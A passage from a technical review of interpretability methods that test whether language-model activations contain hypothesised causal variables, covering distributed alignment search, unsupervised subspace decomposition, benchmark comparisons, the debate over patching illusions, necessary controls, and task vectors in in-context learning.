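Geiger and colleagues measure the result with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs for which the patched network and the altered program give the same answer. An IIA of 100% means that the network behaves on these pairs as if it contained the program's variables. Chance accuracy depends on the task, because the swap leaves the right answer unchanged on some pairs.

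DAS needs a program, pairs of inputs that distinguish it from rival programs, and a choice of layer, position and subspace dimension k. It assumes that the variable occupies a linear subspace at that layer and position. If IIA is low, the program may be wrong, but the variable could also be in another layer, need more dimensions or be encoded nonlinearly, or gradient descent could have stopped at a poor solution. DAS cannot discover variables that are not in the program being tested.

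#### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network that compares pairs of objects. It receives four objects and should answer "true" if both pairs match or if neither does:

(w = x) = (y = z)

A natural program computes w = x and y = z separately and then compares the results. The network is small and feed-forward, and it solves the task perfectly. In one version, whose first layer had 16 neurons, IIA in that layer for both variables together was 88% with one rotated coordinate per variable, 97% with two and 100% with eight. Eight per variable uses up the whole layer, so the 97% with two is better evidence that the variables occupy a small subspace. The best alignments with groups of individual neurons reached only 73%.

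The researchers then tried a program whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object. Its IIA stayed near chance (50%) in every layer. They also could not find the first object's identity within the subspace for w = x, where IIA was 51%. The network apparently represents whether the objects match without keeping their identities in that subspace. These figures come from the training pairs and the best of three runs, so they show that a good alignment exists but don't measure how well it works on new pairs.

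A second experiment shows why it matters to try dividing the subspace. The team fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs in a single word. For example, "a man is in a taxi" entails "a man is in a car". The program has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. In layer 9, with 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable, IIA was 100%. But the subspace for word entailment divided almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of 97 to 98%. The subspace that seemed to represent entailment was storing the two words, from which later layers could work out the entailment.

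A high IIA also means little if the program is trivial. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers between 1 and 10. A program whose only intermediate variable is the final sum had perfect IIA in every layer. This shows that 256 dimensions are enough to carry the input's effect on the answer, but it doesn't show how the model adds.

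Tests of more specific programs showed that DAS could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, programs that first add two of the numbers were only partly accurate. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the model represents different quantities for different inputs. No single program of this kind describes the middle layers, so a better search for one would not have helped.

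The opposite error can also occur: a flexible enough search can find a subspace that works under patching even if training did not create the corresponding variable there. In untrained networks with random weights, Geiger and colleagues could not raise IIA above chance when the hidden layer was small, but they could when it was orders of magnitude wider than the input.

### Learning the number of dimensions

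Standard DAS requires a separate search for every value of k. For an activation with 1,024 dimensions, this could mean 1,024 runs. Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns k together with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate i a weight between 0 and 1:

M_i = σ((i − a)/β) × σ((b − i)/β)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and a and b are the boundaries of the block of coordinates that belongs to a variable. The patch takes a share M_i of coordinate i from the source and the rest from the base. Because M_i changes smoothly with a and b, gradient descent can move the boundaries and so change how many coordinates are swapped.

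The parameter β controls how sharp the boundaries are. With a = 0, b = 3 and β = 1, coordinate 2 has a weight of 0.64 and coordinate 5, which lies outside the block, has a weight of 0.12. At β = 0.1, these weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. Training gradually lowers β, and for the final evaluation the researchers round all weights to 0 or 1.

The loss that Wu and colleagues give has no term that rewards a small subspace, so the learned k is a size at which the patches work, and a smaller k might also work. To estimate how many dimensions a behaviour needs, one would have to add a penalty on subspace size or repeat the search with tighter limits on k.

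Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters that researchers at Stanford trained to follow instructions. The prompt gives a lower and an upper price and asks the model to say "yes" only if an amount lies between them. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The team compared four programs:

| Intermediate variables | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
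|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower price? | About 85% or more | About 50% |
| Is it above the lower price, and is it below the upper? | About 85% or more | About 50% |
| The midpoint between the two prices | About 72% | About 60% |
| The two prices as one interval | About 72% | About 60% |

All four programs would solve the task, so Alpaca's answers alone could not distinguish them. The patching results clearly support the first two. IIA can exceed the model's own accuracy, because a patch sometimes puts the model in a better state than it reached on its own. The highest scores also understate the gap between the programs, because the two less successful ones started from a higher baseline.

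*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used Boundless DAS to study how models choose pronouns, and found several candidate subspaces for this one behaviour. A typical prompt refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", and the model has to fill in the pronoun in another sentence about the technician. Three possible mechanisms predict different answers: group binding retrieves the pronoun that the text used for the technician ("they"), recency repeats the latest pronoun ("she"), and stereotype chooses the pronoun that the model associates with the occupation ("he").

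Trinley and colleagues built three sets of 14,400 examples in which two mechanisms agree on the source's pronoun and the third can differ. In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, IIA at the best layer for each mechanism ranged from 60% to 100%. To test whether the subspaces were distinct, they froze each learned rotation and ran it on all three datasets. In Qwen2.5-7B, the recency rotation scored 90% on the dataset meant to isolate recency, while the group binding rotation scored 32% and the stereotype rotation 39%. On the dataset meant to isolate stereotype, the recency rotation scored 53%, stereotype 81% and group binding 94%.

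The group-binding rotation did better than the stereotype rotation on the dataset designed for stereotype, and the researchers describe the two as behaving like one overlapping subspace. Finding a subspace for each of three hypotheses therefore does not show that there are three mechanisms, and the evidence supports two separable subspaces better than three.

The paper also reports that a mixture of the three mechanisms explains 91 to 99.5% of model behaviour, measured by how closely the mixture's predicted pronoun probabilities match the model's. To fit the mixture, the researchers patched whole activation vectors without using the learned rotations, so the match does not show that the three subspaces together produce the behaviour. In OLMo-2-13B, leaving group binding out of the mixture improved the match from 95.3% to 97.5%.

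### Neighbour distance minimisation

One can also divide the whole activation space into subspaces and then see what each contains, instead of searching for one variable. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) does this with neighbour distance minimisation, which needs no labels or program.

Superposition does little harm when features rarely occur together, and some features never do. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "under". Huang and Hahn therefore base their method on the assumption that each group of mutually exclusive features shares a subspace. They expect the subspaces of different groups to be perpendicular, because features from different groups can occur at the same time.

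They checked this on a small network that had to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. After training, directions within a group overlapped, while directions from different groups were perpendicular.

To find such subspaces from the activations, one divides the coordinates into blocks and looks for the rotation of the space that minimizes the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within each block. For example, the four activations (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) hold one binary variable in each coordinate. If each coordinate is a block, every activation has a neighbour at distance zero in both blocks, because another activation has the same value there. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the values in the first block are 0, 0.71, 0.71 and 1.41. The two middle activations still coincide,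 but the outer two are each 0.71 from their nearest neighbour. The second block has the same average distance, so the sum of the two averages rises from 0 to 0.71.

The wrong rotation mixes the variables, which gives more combinations of values and spreads the activations out. Huang and Hahn also give an interpretation that doesn't rely on groups of exclusive features. Roughly, smaller distances mean lower entropy within the subspaces. Because rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole space, this makes the subspaces less dependent on each other.

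Gradient descent can learn the rotation but not the number of blocks, so the method starts with small blocks of equal size and estimates the mutual information between them during training. It merges any two blocks whose mutual information, relative to their size, exceeds a threshold. Training stops when no pair exceeds the threshold.

#### The test on GPT-2 Small

Huang and Hahn tested the result on GPT-2 Small because earlier studies had worked out some of its circuits. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave the book to" with "Ann". Another completes a span of years with a later year. They used these circuits to pick five cases in which they knew what information the model uses at a certain layer, such as the previous token or the position of the repeated name.

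For each case, they patched each subspace in turn with activations from an input that differed in this information. If the partition is good, one subspace should produce most of the effect. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and approaches 1 if one subspace has all of it. Based on examples, they judged values above 0.6 satisfactory.

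| Partition | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Principal components, smallest block gets the most variance | 0.38 |
| Principal components, smallest block gets the least variance | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original neurons | 0.21 |

The averages include versions of the score that correct for the size and variance of each subspace. Without these corrections, the clusters of sparse autoencoder features scored higher in two of the five cases (0.73 to 0.63 and 0.74 to 0.50). The table also shows the new method with its best settings, which gives it an advantage.

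Larger models lack such well-understood circuits, so the researchers used prompts that contradict what the model has learned. One prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asks for his field. In a layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method found a 256-dimensional subspace that affected recall of the learned answer, "Physics", but not copying from the prompt. Another, with 64 dimensions, mainly affected copying. The baselines tended to affect both.

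The method can't isolate very small subspaces, because in these experiments it started with blocks of at least 32 dimensions. It also can't separate variables whose subspaces are not perpendicular, and Huang and Hahn found no clear meaning for some of the smaller subspaces. Among other methods that don't use labels, the Jacobian lens starts from how activations affect later outputs, while stochastic parameter decomposition breaks up a network's weights instead of its activations.

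### How the methods compare

The broadest comparison of methods is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). It specifies variables that a model might use for a task and measures how well each method finds them. The score on most tasks is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out inputs. For example, the variable in multiple-choice questions is the position of the right choice. In arithmetic problems, it is whether to carry a one to the tens column, and in questions about cities, it is the city's country, continent or language.

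DAS learns its directions from the hypothesised program. In the benchmark, the other methods start with fixed directions, which may be single neurons, principal components or features of a sparse autoencoder, and learn from the program which of them to swap. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation vector.

In a later competition on the same benchmark, one team extended DAS in two ways by adding nonlinear functions to the training of the subspace (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One version uses a single nonlinear function, and the other also includes a small neural network. The following scores are for Llama-3.1-8B, with the average over layers first and the best layer in brackets.

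| Method | Position of the right choice | Carrying a one | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% (91%) | 54% (65%) | 58% (64%) |
| Selected neurons | 66% (73%) | 47% (58%) | 53% (59%) |
| Selected principal components | 53% (74%) | 37% (56%) | 48% (54%) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58% (65%) | 38% (55%) | 50% (57%) |
| Whole vector | 46% (68%) | 35% (45%) | 47% (53%) |
| DAS with one nonlinear function | No entry | 53% (65%) | 70% (79%) |
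| DAS with a small network | 81% (94%) | No entry | 70% (78%) |

DAS is clearly the best of the original methods in this table, as Mueller and colleagues expected, since only DAS builds its directions for the variable in question. On a set of school science questions, however, principal components scored 72% for the position of the right choice, against 74% for DAS. Principal components did much worse on the simpler multiple-choice questions. Mueller and colleagues suspect this is because they had only about 100 examples for computing the directions.

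Sparse autoencoder features did no better than single neurons, and usually somewhat worse. This is disappointing because sparse autoencoders are meant to find more meaningful units than neurons. However, the benchmark tests whether selected features match a variable chosen by researchers, not how useful the features are for finding variables nobody has thought of, which is one of the main reasons to train a sparse autoencoder.

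No method gave convincing evidence of a variable for carrying a one. Results were at chance in the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, and only slightly encouraging in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not add in this way or may encode the variable nonlinearly. The first extension of DAS did not help with this variable either, although it raised the average score for a city's country by 12 points.

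The benchmark excludes every example that the model gets wrong, so it measures how well a method finds subspaces that carry correct answers. This is the right test for a mediator, but a bottleneck that limits performance should be detectable in the model's errors. A method could therefore score highest on this benchmark without being any better at finding limiting bottlenecks.

The gains from the nonlinear extensions need further checks, because a flexible enough search can learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the model. Arad and colleagues compare this to the old problem of probes that memorise their labels, and ask for controls that distinguish finding the variable from computing it.

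## How interventions can mislead, and which controls help

A successful patch shows that changing a subspace can change the output, but not that the network uses that subspace when it runs without intervention. Makelov and colleagues showed for distributed alignment search (DAS) that, even when the search is purely linear, a patch can change the output through a subspace the network doesn't normally use. This matters for the first two premises of a bottleneck claim: that changing the subspace's content changes the behaviour, and that no other route can serve the same function.

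### The patching illusion

A patch along a direction can work only if the source and the base differ along that direction and later layers respond to changes along it. Makelov and colleagues point out that a direction can meet these two conditions through two unrelated parts. The "disconnected" part differs between inputs but does not affect later layers. The "dormant" part would affect later layers if it changed, but it has the same value for all natural inputs.

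The smallest example has two coordinates. Coordinate 1 encodes a concept as −1 or 1 and affects nothing. Coordinate 2 drives the output and is always 0. The base is (−1, 0), the source is (1, 0), and we patch along v = (1, 1)/√2. The activations differ by (2, 0), whose projection onto v is (1, 1), so

h_new = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output moves from 0 to 1. An experimenter who expected the concept to raise the output would call this a success, but the change went through a coordinate that neither run used. Patching the whole activation gives (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0. Patching the complement of v gives (0, −1) and lowers the output to −1. The complement control exposes this case because patching everything except v should have done nothing if v alone carried the concept's effect.

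It doesn't expose every case. Makelov and colleagues also describe a network that turns an input x into three hidden units, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The unit h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant and h₃ carries the signal. The table shows the results for a base input of x = 1 and a source input of x = 5.

| What we patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
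| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Everything except h₃ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Everything except (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 5) | 1 |
| The whole layer | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The illusory direction passes both tests, as h₃ does. When the output is a linear function of the activation, the effects of patching a subspace and of patching its complement add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. In the two-coordinate example the total was zero, so an effect of 1 from the subspace required an effect of −1 from the complement. The complement control therefore detects an illusion in a component that has no overall effect, but may miss one in a component that also carries the real signal.

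#### Evidence from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small as it completed sentences such as "When Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave the book to". Wang and colleagues had concluded that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to copy the other name. The feed-forward block (MLP) of layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing. It has 3,072 hidden activations and writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its hidden dimensions are disconnected from its output.

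The team used DAS to find one direction for name position in these hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much each patch reduced the gap between the scores of the right and the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name scored higher on average. They then repeated each patch using only the part of the direction that later components read. Every direction in the residual stream reaches some later component, so there they kept only the part that three of the name-copying heads read.

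| What they patched | Reduction in score gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction, connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction depends heavily on its disconnected part, and the whole MLP activation has no helpful effect. The residual stream direction keeps nearly all its effect without the disconnected part. Overfitting doesn't explain the difference, because the test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that were absent from training. The choice of a single dimension doesn't explain it either, because a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP activations reduced the gap by 62%, but by only 17% once the team patched its disconnected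 and connected parts separately.

In the most informative test, the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones, and DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. The illusory direction therefore seems to exist because the MLP sits between heads that write a signal and heads that read it, regardless of what the MLP has learned. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components.

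Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. A patch along one MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching only the connected part of that direction, or the whole MLP activation, had almost no such effect. This may explain why ROME, which edits a fact by making a rank-1 change to an MLP's output matrix, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, as Hase and colleagues had found. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits by intervening on one direction, and the effect almost disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the layer stores the fact.

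### The reply

Several of the researchers who developed DAS reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They regard these directions as discoveries about distributed representations. Natural inputs vary along many directions, and there is no reason to expect these to exclude the ones that later layers ignore. So a direction that truly carries a signal may also have a disconnected part.

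They illustrate this with h₃ in the three-unit network, which both sides agree carries the signal. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the connected part alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 rather than to 5, so by this test h₃ would also be an illusion.

This calculation leaves the connected part at its length of 0.45, but patching along a line requires a vector of length one. Normalising it gives an output of 5, and the test no longer classifies h₃ as illusory. Wu and colleagues write that normalising would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network it removes the illusion. Their broader point still holds, because the test then also fails to identify the direction that is illusory. The output weights respond to only one direction, so the connected parts of both candidates lie along the same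 line. The test can be more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where the connected part can point anywhere in 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The patch flips 4.2% of answers in a model that gets about 91% right, which they see as a failure to find anything. The score gap can also exaggerate a small effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap shrinks by half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several heads contribute to this task, so no single component should be expected to flip the answer. Three components with the same effect as the MLP direction would together flip it.

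The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. The matching program, "return the source's answer", is trivial, and a direction fitted to one pair probably doesn't work for any other. The name task doesn't have this problem, because its test prompts were new.

The two groups agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, patching the residual stream flipped the answer as predicted in 70% of cases, while patching the MLP did so in 4%. They also conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version of the illusion paper published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024.

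The remaining disagreement is about what counts as a representation. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between illusory and faithful directions is artificial in the three-unit network, because rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction look like the faithful one. They also consider whether the MLP contains two real subspaces whose effects normally cancel, so that patching one reveals it. They think this is unlikely because random weights produce the same result. Their reading is the better one for the question of mediation. If patching the whole MLP activation doesn't transfer name position, then name position doesn't reach the answer through that MLP in a normal run, whether or not the direction inside it counts as a representation.

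### Activations the network never produces

No input produces the patched state (0, 1) in the two-coordinate example. Grant and colleagues show how easily patching creates such states. Suppose instead that the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. They prove that patching between enough pairs of natural activations will produce such a point for almost any shape, the exception being a box whose sides line up with the patched coordinates.

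In their reply, Wu and colleagues write that interchange interventions stay within the range of natural activations by construction. This is true of patching a whole layer but not of patching a subspace. Even patching h₃ produces (1, 0, 5), an activation that no input produces, because h₁ and h₃ are equal for every input.

Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in trained networks for three methods: patching with a difference of class averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's approximation of them, and Boundless DAS. All three moved activations further from the natural distribution than natural samples differ from one another. The researchers stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods' results, because whether the divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made.

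An intervention that creates a state the network never normally reaches is harmless when the difference doesn't affect later computation. If a later layer uses only the sign of a variable, changing its value from 2 to 7 has no effect, even if 7 never occurs alongside the other values present. In the three-unit network, the states (1, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 1) give the same output as (5, 0, 5), so they don't undermine the claim that the layer passes x on, but they can undermine a claim about which unit carries x.

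Harmful divergence switches on a part of the network that natural inputs leave off. Grant and colleagues construct an example with four inputs and three units, each of which outputs zero if its total is negative:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs A if any unit is active. The A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates u₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates u₂. The B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now outputs A as intended. But the only active unit is u₃, which no natural input activates, so the intervention produces A through a mechanism that the network never uses on its own.

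Staying close to the average isn't a complete safeguard either. The average of the two A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), activates none of the units, so the network would not classify it as A. This is a reason to be cautious about ablations that replace an activation with its average.

A patch can also seem harmless in the context where an experimenter tests it but cause harm in another. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, whose score depends on u₃ and on a number from the context. When that number is 0.5, the patched network still outputs A. When it is 0.8, the network outputs C, although none of the natural activations would produce C at that value. No finite set of tests can rule out such effects in every context.

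To partly reduce the divergence between patched and natural activations, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS training loss that pulls patched activations towards the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. On the price task first used to test Boundless DAS, giving this term a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). On synthetic data, training with only a modified version of the term cut the distance to the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting subspaces worked better on classes outside the training set. The modified version has only been tried in such simple settings, and neither version distinguishes harmful from harmless divergence. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling them apart, though they think large and varied test sets are enough for many practical purposes.

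### Several explanations that pass the same test

A patch may avoid all these problems and still fail to single out one subspace. In the three-unit network, patching along a unit vector v = (v₁, v₂, v₃) transfers x perfectly whenever

(v₁ + v₃)(2v₂ + v₃) = 1

Infinitely many directions satisfy this condition, including h₃ and (1, 1, 0)/√2, which are orthogonal to each other. Each gives a subspace that works, so two searches might return different ones.

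Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive-or, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute this in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a". The researchers tested two candidate programs on all groups of neurons, and each program reached an IIA of 100% in more than one place.

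They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for parts of the network that compute exclusive-or on their own and then asking what each neuron in them represents. Again they found many parts that computed it perfectly, and several consistent interpretations for a given part. So neither strategy identified a unique program or a unique location for it, even with perfect scores and an exhaustive search.

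One answer is that explanations needn't be unique, since scientists often accept several for one phenomenon when they serve different purposes or simplify it in different ways. Méloux and colleagues anticipated this answer and held the purpose and type of simplification fixed, so the explanations they found do conflict. They grant that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not care, and they discuss requiring an explanation to meet several complementary criteria. Wu and colleagues accept that the three-unit network has more than one explanation. They compare this to computing x as x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways, and say it arises because linear algebra has no preferred set of axes.

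Both answers are reasonable if the goal is control. They help less with a bottleneck claim, which depends on the subspace's location and width. If two perpendicular lines each transfer the whole effect, neither result shows that the signal has to pass through that line. It is unclear how far the result carries over to large models, where nobody can enumerate the candidates. More training tasks might rule out some candidates, but the larger number of dimensions would presumably add new ones.

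### Non-linear alignment maps

The problem becomes much worse if the search isn't restricted to linear subspaces. DAS only rotates the activations before assigning parts of them to a program's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine the case where this alignment map can be any invertible function.

They prove that any program that solves a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. Because each activation identifies its input, a sufficiently flexible map can itself compute any of the program's variables from the activation. After a swap, it can choose an activation that makes the network give the program's answer. The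 network only has to supply the input and produce the output.

Experiments support this even for networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested a reversible neural network as the alignment map on the name task with Pythia, a family of language models. Only the two larger models they tested, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet the map reached an IIA of 100% in models of every size before training, when their weights were random. When the task was to compare two pairs of objects, a flexible map reached an IIA of more than 80% in a small random network. With linear maps, the equality variables become harder to find in the last layer, but this pattern disappeared with the flexible map.

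Even flexible maps can fail in practice. For the program that stores the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near chance with all the maps, which the researchers attribute to the maps being too small. More importantly, the maps for the name task generalised to new prompts with familiar names but failed when the prompts used names absent from training. Good results on held-out prompts can therefore mislead if the prompts don't also include new names.

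Keeping the map linear is a partial control. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's IIA rose with the model's performance and approached 100% only at the end of training, while an eight-layer non-linear map's IIA was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this intuitively favours linear maps, but that they can't justify the preference formally. Some variables may be encoded non-linearly, and a linear map would miss them. Linear maps' IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

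Researchers who train probes faced the same trade-off between flexibility and accuracy and never settled it. The non-linear extensions of DAS in the previous section could be checked by running the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If the gains in accuracy appeared there too, that would show the search had learned the variable rather than found it in the model.

### Self-repair

The problems so far mostly make a subspace look more important than it is. Self-repair has the opposite effect, because when an experimenter ablates a component, a backup route of the kind described earlier restores part of the lost output. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, named this the hydra effect and found that it can cause patching of whole components to miss important ones. In GPT-2 Small, the attention heads that provide this backup in the name task are known as backup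 name movers.

Suppose head A adds 3 to the score of the right answer. Head B, in a later layer, adds nothing while A is active but adds 2.4 if A is ablated. Ablating A therefore lowers the score from 3 to 2.4, so A seems to account for only 20% of the score, even though A supplied all of it in the normal run. Ablating A while holding B's contribution at its normal value of zero lowers the score to 0.

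The first measurement shows how much the network loses without A, and the second shows how much A contributes during normal operation. Only the first bears directly on premise 2, but a researcher who relies on it alone might conclude that the network never used A. Holding B fixed can also mislead, because the network would never leave both A and B inactive, and the result may reflect that unnatural combination.

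A large drop in performance can also mislead. Suppose an activation has the value 10 along some direction for every input, and the next layer subtracts 10. Setting the value to zero shifts the result by 10 and may ruin every answer, even though the direction holds no information about the input. Replacing the value with its average, or with the value from another input, leaves the result unchanged. Ablation can thus overstate how necessary a direction is when later layers depend on a constant, and it can understate this when the network has a backup.

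Testing components one at a time can also miss a computation that is spread over many of them. Wu and colleagues aligned name position with each attention head in layer 8 separately and got an IIA of 0% for every head, although the output of the whole attention block reached about 48%. Aligning the two most important heads together gave less than 20%. Each head may push the answer in the right direction without being able to flip it alone, so a low score for one component doesn't show that the network doesn't use it.

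### What each control rules out

A matched-rank control repeats the intervention on a random subspace of the same dimension, to rule out that any intervention of that rank would have the same effect. This control alone is easy to pass. If the output depends linearly on the activation, a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space transfers on average k/d of the full effect, which is 1.7% for 70 dimensions out of 4,096. Random subspaces also change the activation less, so researchers should match the size of the change as well. The illusory MLP direction would easily beat a random one. A harder test trains the control in the same way as the candidate, for example by running DAS on a layer with random weights. This test showed that the MLP direction's effect depended little on what the network had learned.

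The complement control patches everything outside the subspace. If the answer still changes to the source's, the subspace is not the only route through that layer. Researchers should also report the effect of patching the whole activation, because the typical sign of the illusion is that patching the subspace has a large effect while patching the whole component has none. The complement control does not test routes that bypass the layer. This is one reason Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where everything that earlier layers have written at a position has to pass.

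Cross-task controls apply the same intervention to prompts that require a different behaviour. They can show that a subspace acts as a general on-off switch, or that the intervention damages the model. They are also the best available check for effects that appear only in some contexts, like the answer C in the example from Grant and colleagues. An effect on a second task doesn't rule out a role for the subspace in the first, because the two tasks may share a variable.

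Testing on held-out inputs rules out memorisation, provided the new inputs differ in whatever the search could have memorised. When Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on prompts with only two names, its effect was much larger on those prompts than on others. Sutter and colleagues had to test on new names, not just new prompts, to show that the non-linear maps relied on memorisation. Held-out inputs don't rule out the illusion, because the disconnected and dormant directions exist for new inputs too.

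The natural-range check compares patched activations with those that real inputs produce and looks for units that become active only after the patch. This can reveal a dormant route that all the other controls miss. In the three-unit network, it flags (3, 2, 1) because h₂ is otherwise always 0, and passes (1, 0, 5) because each unit has a value that occurs naturally. But the result depends on the choice of axes. In the rotated coordinates that Makelov and colleagues describe, one coordinate is 0 for every natural input. It stays at 0 when we patch the illusory direction and rises to 2.3 when we patch h₃, so the check now flags the faithful direction. The check therefore needs an independent reason for treating certain units or components as the network's working parts. In a transformer, the division into attention heads and MLPs provides such a reason, but the individual coordinates of the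 residual stream generally do not.

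## Small subspaces that carry the task in a prompt

Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model can answer "Yellow". It infers the task from two examples without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. To produce the answer, its activations must carry information about the task. If a small subspace holds that information, patching the subspace should change which task the model performs (premise 1), and patching everything else should not (premise 2).

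### Task vectors and function vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether one activation could replace the examples in a prompt. They ran a model on some examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and stored the middle-layer residual stream at the final arrow. They then patched this "task vector" into a run whose prompt contained only a new query and an arrow. The vector came from a different query, so it couldn't simply supply the new answer. Across 18 tasks, in models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the patched runs kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy achieved with examples. Without examples or a task vector, accuracy was only 10 to 20%.

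The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed the last item in a list as the answer, the model gave the last item 95% of the time. Patching in the vector for "first item" made the model give the first item 78% of the time.

In the same year, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, describe how to find these heads. The method averages each head's output over many prompts for a task, inserts the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measures how far this restores the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the most effective heads' outputs, and adding it to a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task. Todd and colleagues found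 that function vectors often encode which words are possible answers, but that this information alone isn't enough to reconstruct the vectors.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that the two methods seem to extract similar representations, and that function vectors work mainly when they come from the token just before an answer. But both methods transfer a whole vector, so they don't show how many of its dimensions matter.

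### Concept subspaces in Llama-3-8B

Tang and colleagues addressed this question with 34 relations, such as country to capital, from the CounterFact dataset of facts. They used prompts with 12 examples and tested 90 held-out queries per relation. All the examples in a clean prompt follow one relation, while a corrupted prompt breaks the pattern, for instance by shuffling the answers. Patching the whole residual stream at the final token had almost no effect before layer 15 and a strong effect after layer 21, so they chose layer 30 of the model's 32.

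The subspace is spanned by the leading singular directions of the cross-covariance between the activations and the unembedding vector of the right answer's first token. These directions account for 98% of the sum of squared singular values. In the main experiment, the subspace had 73 dimensions out of 4,096.

| What they patched | Accuracy | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole state | 65.5% | 98.1% |
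| 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
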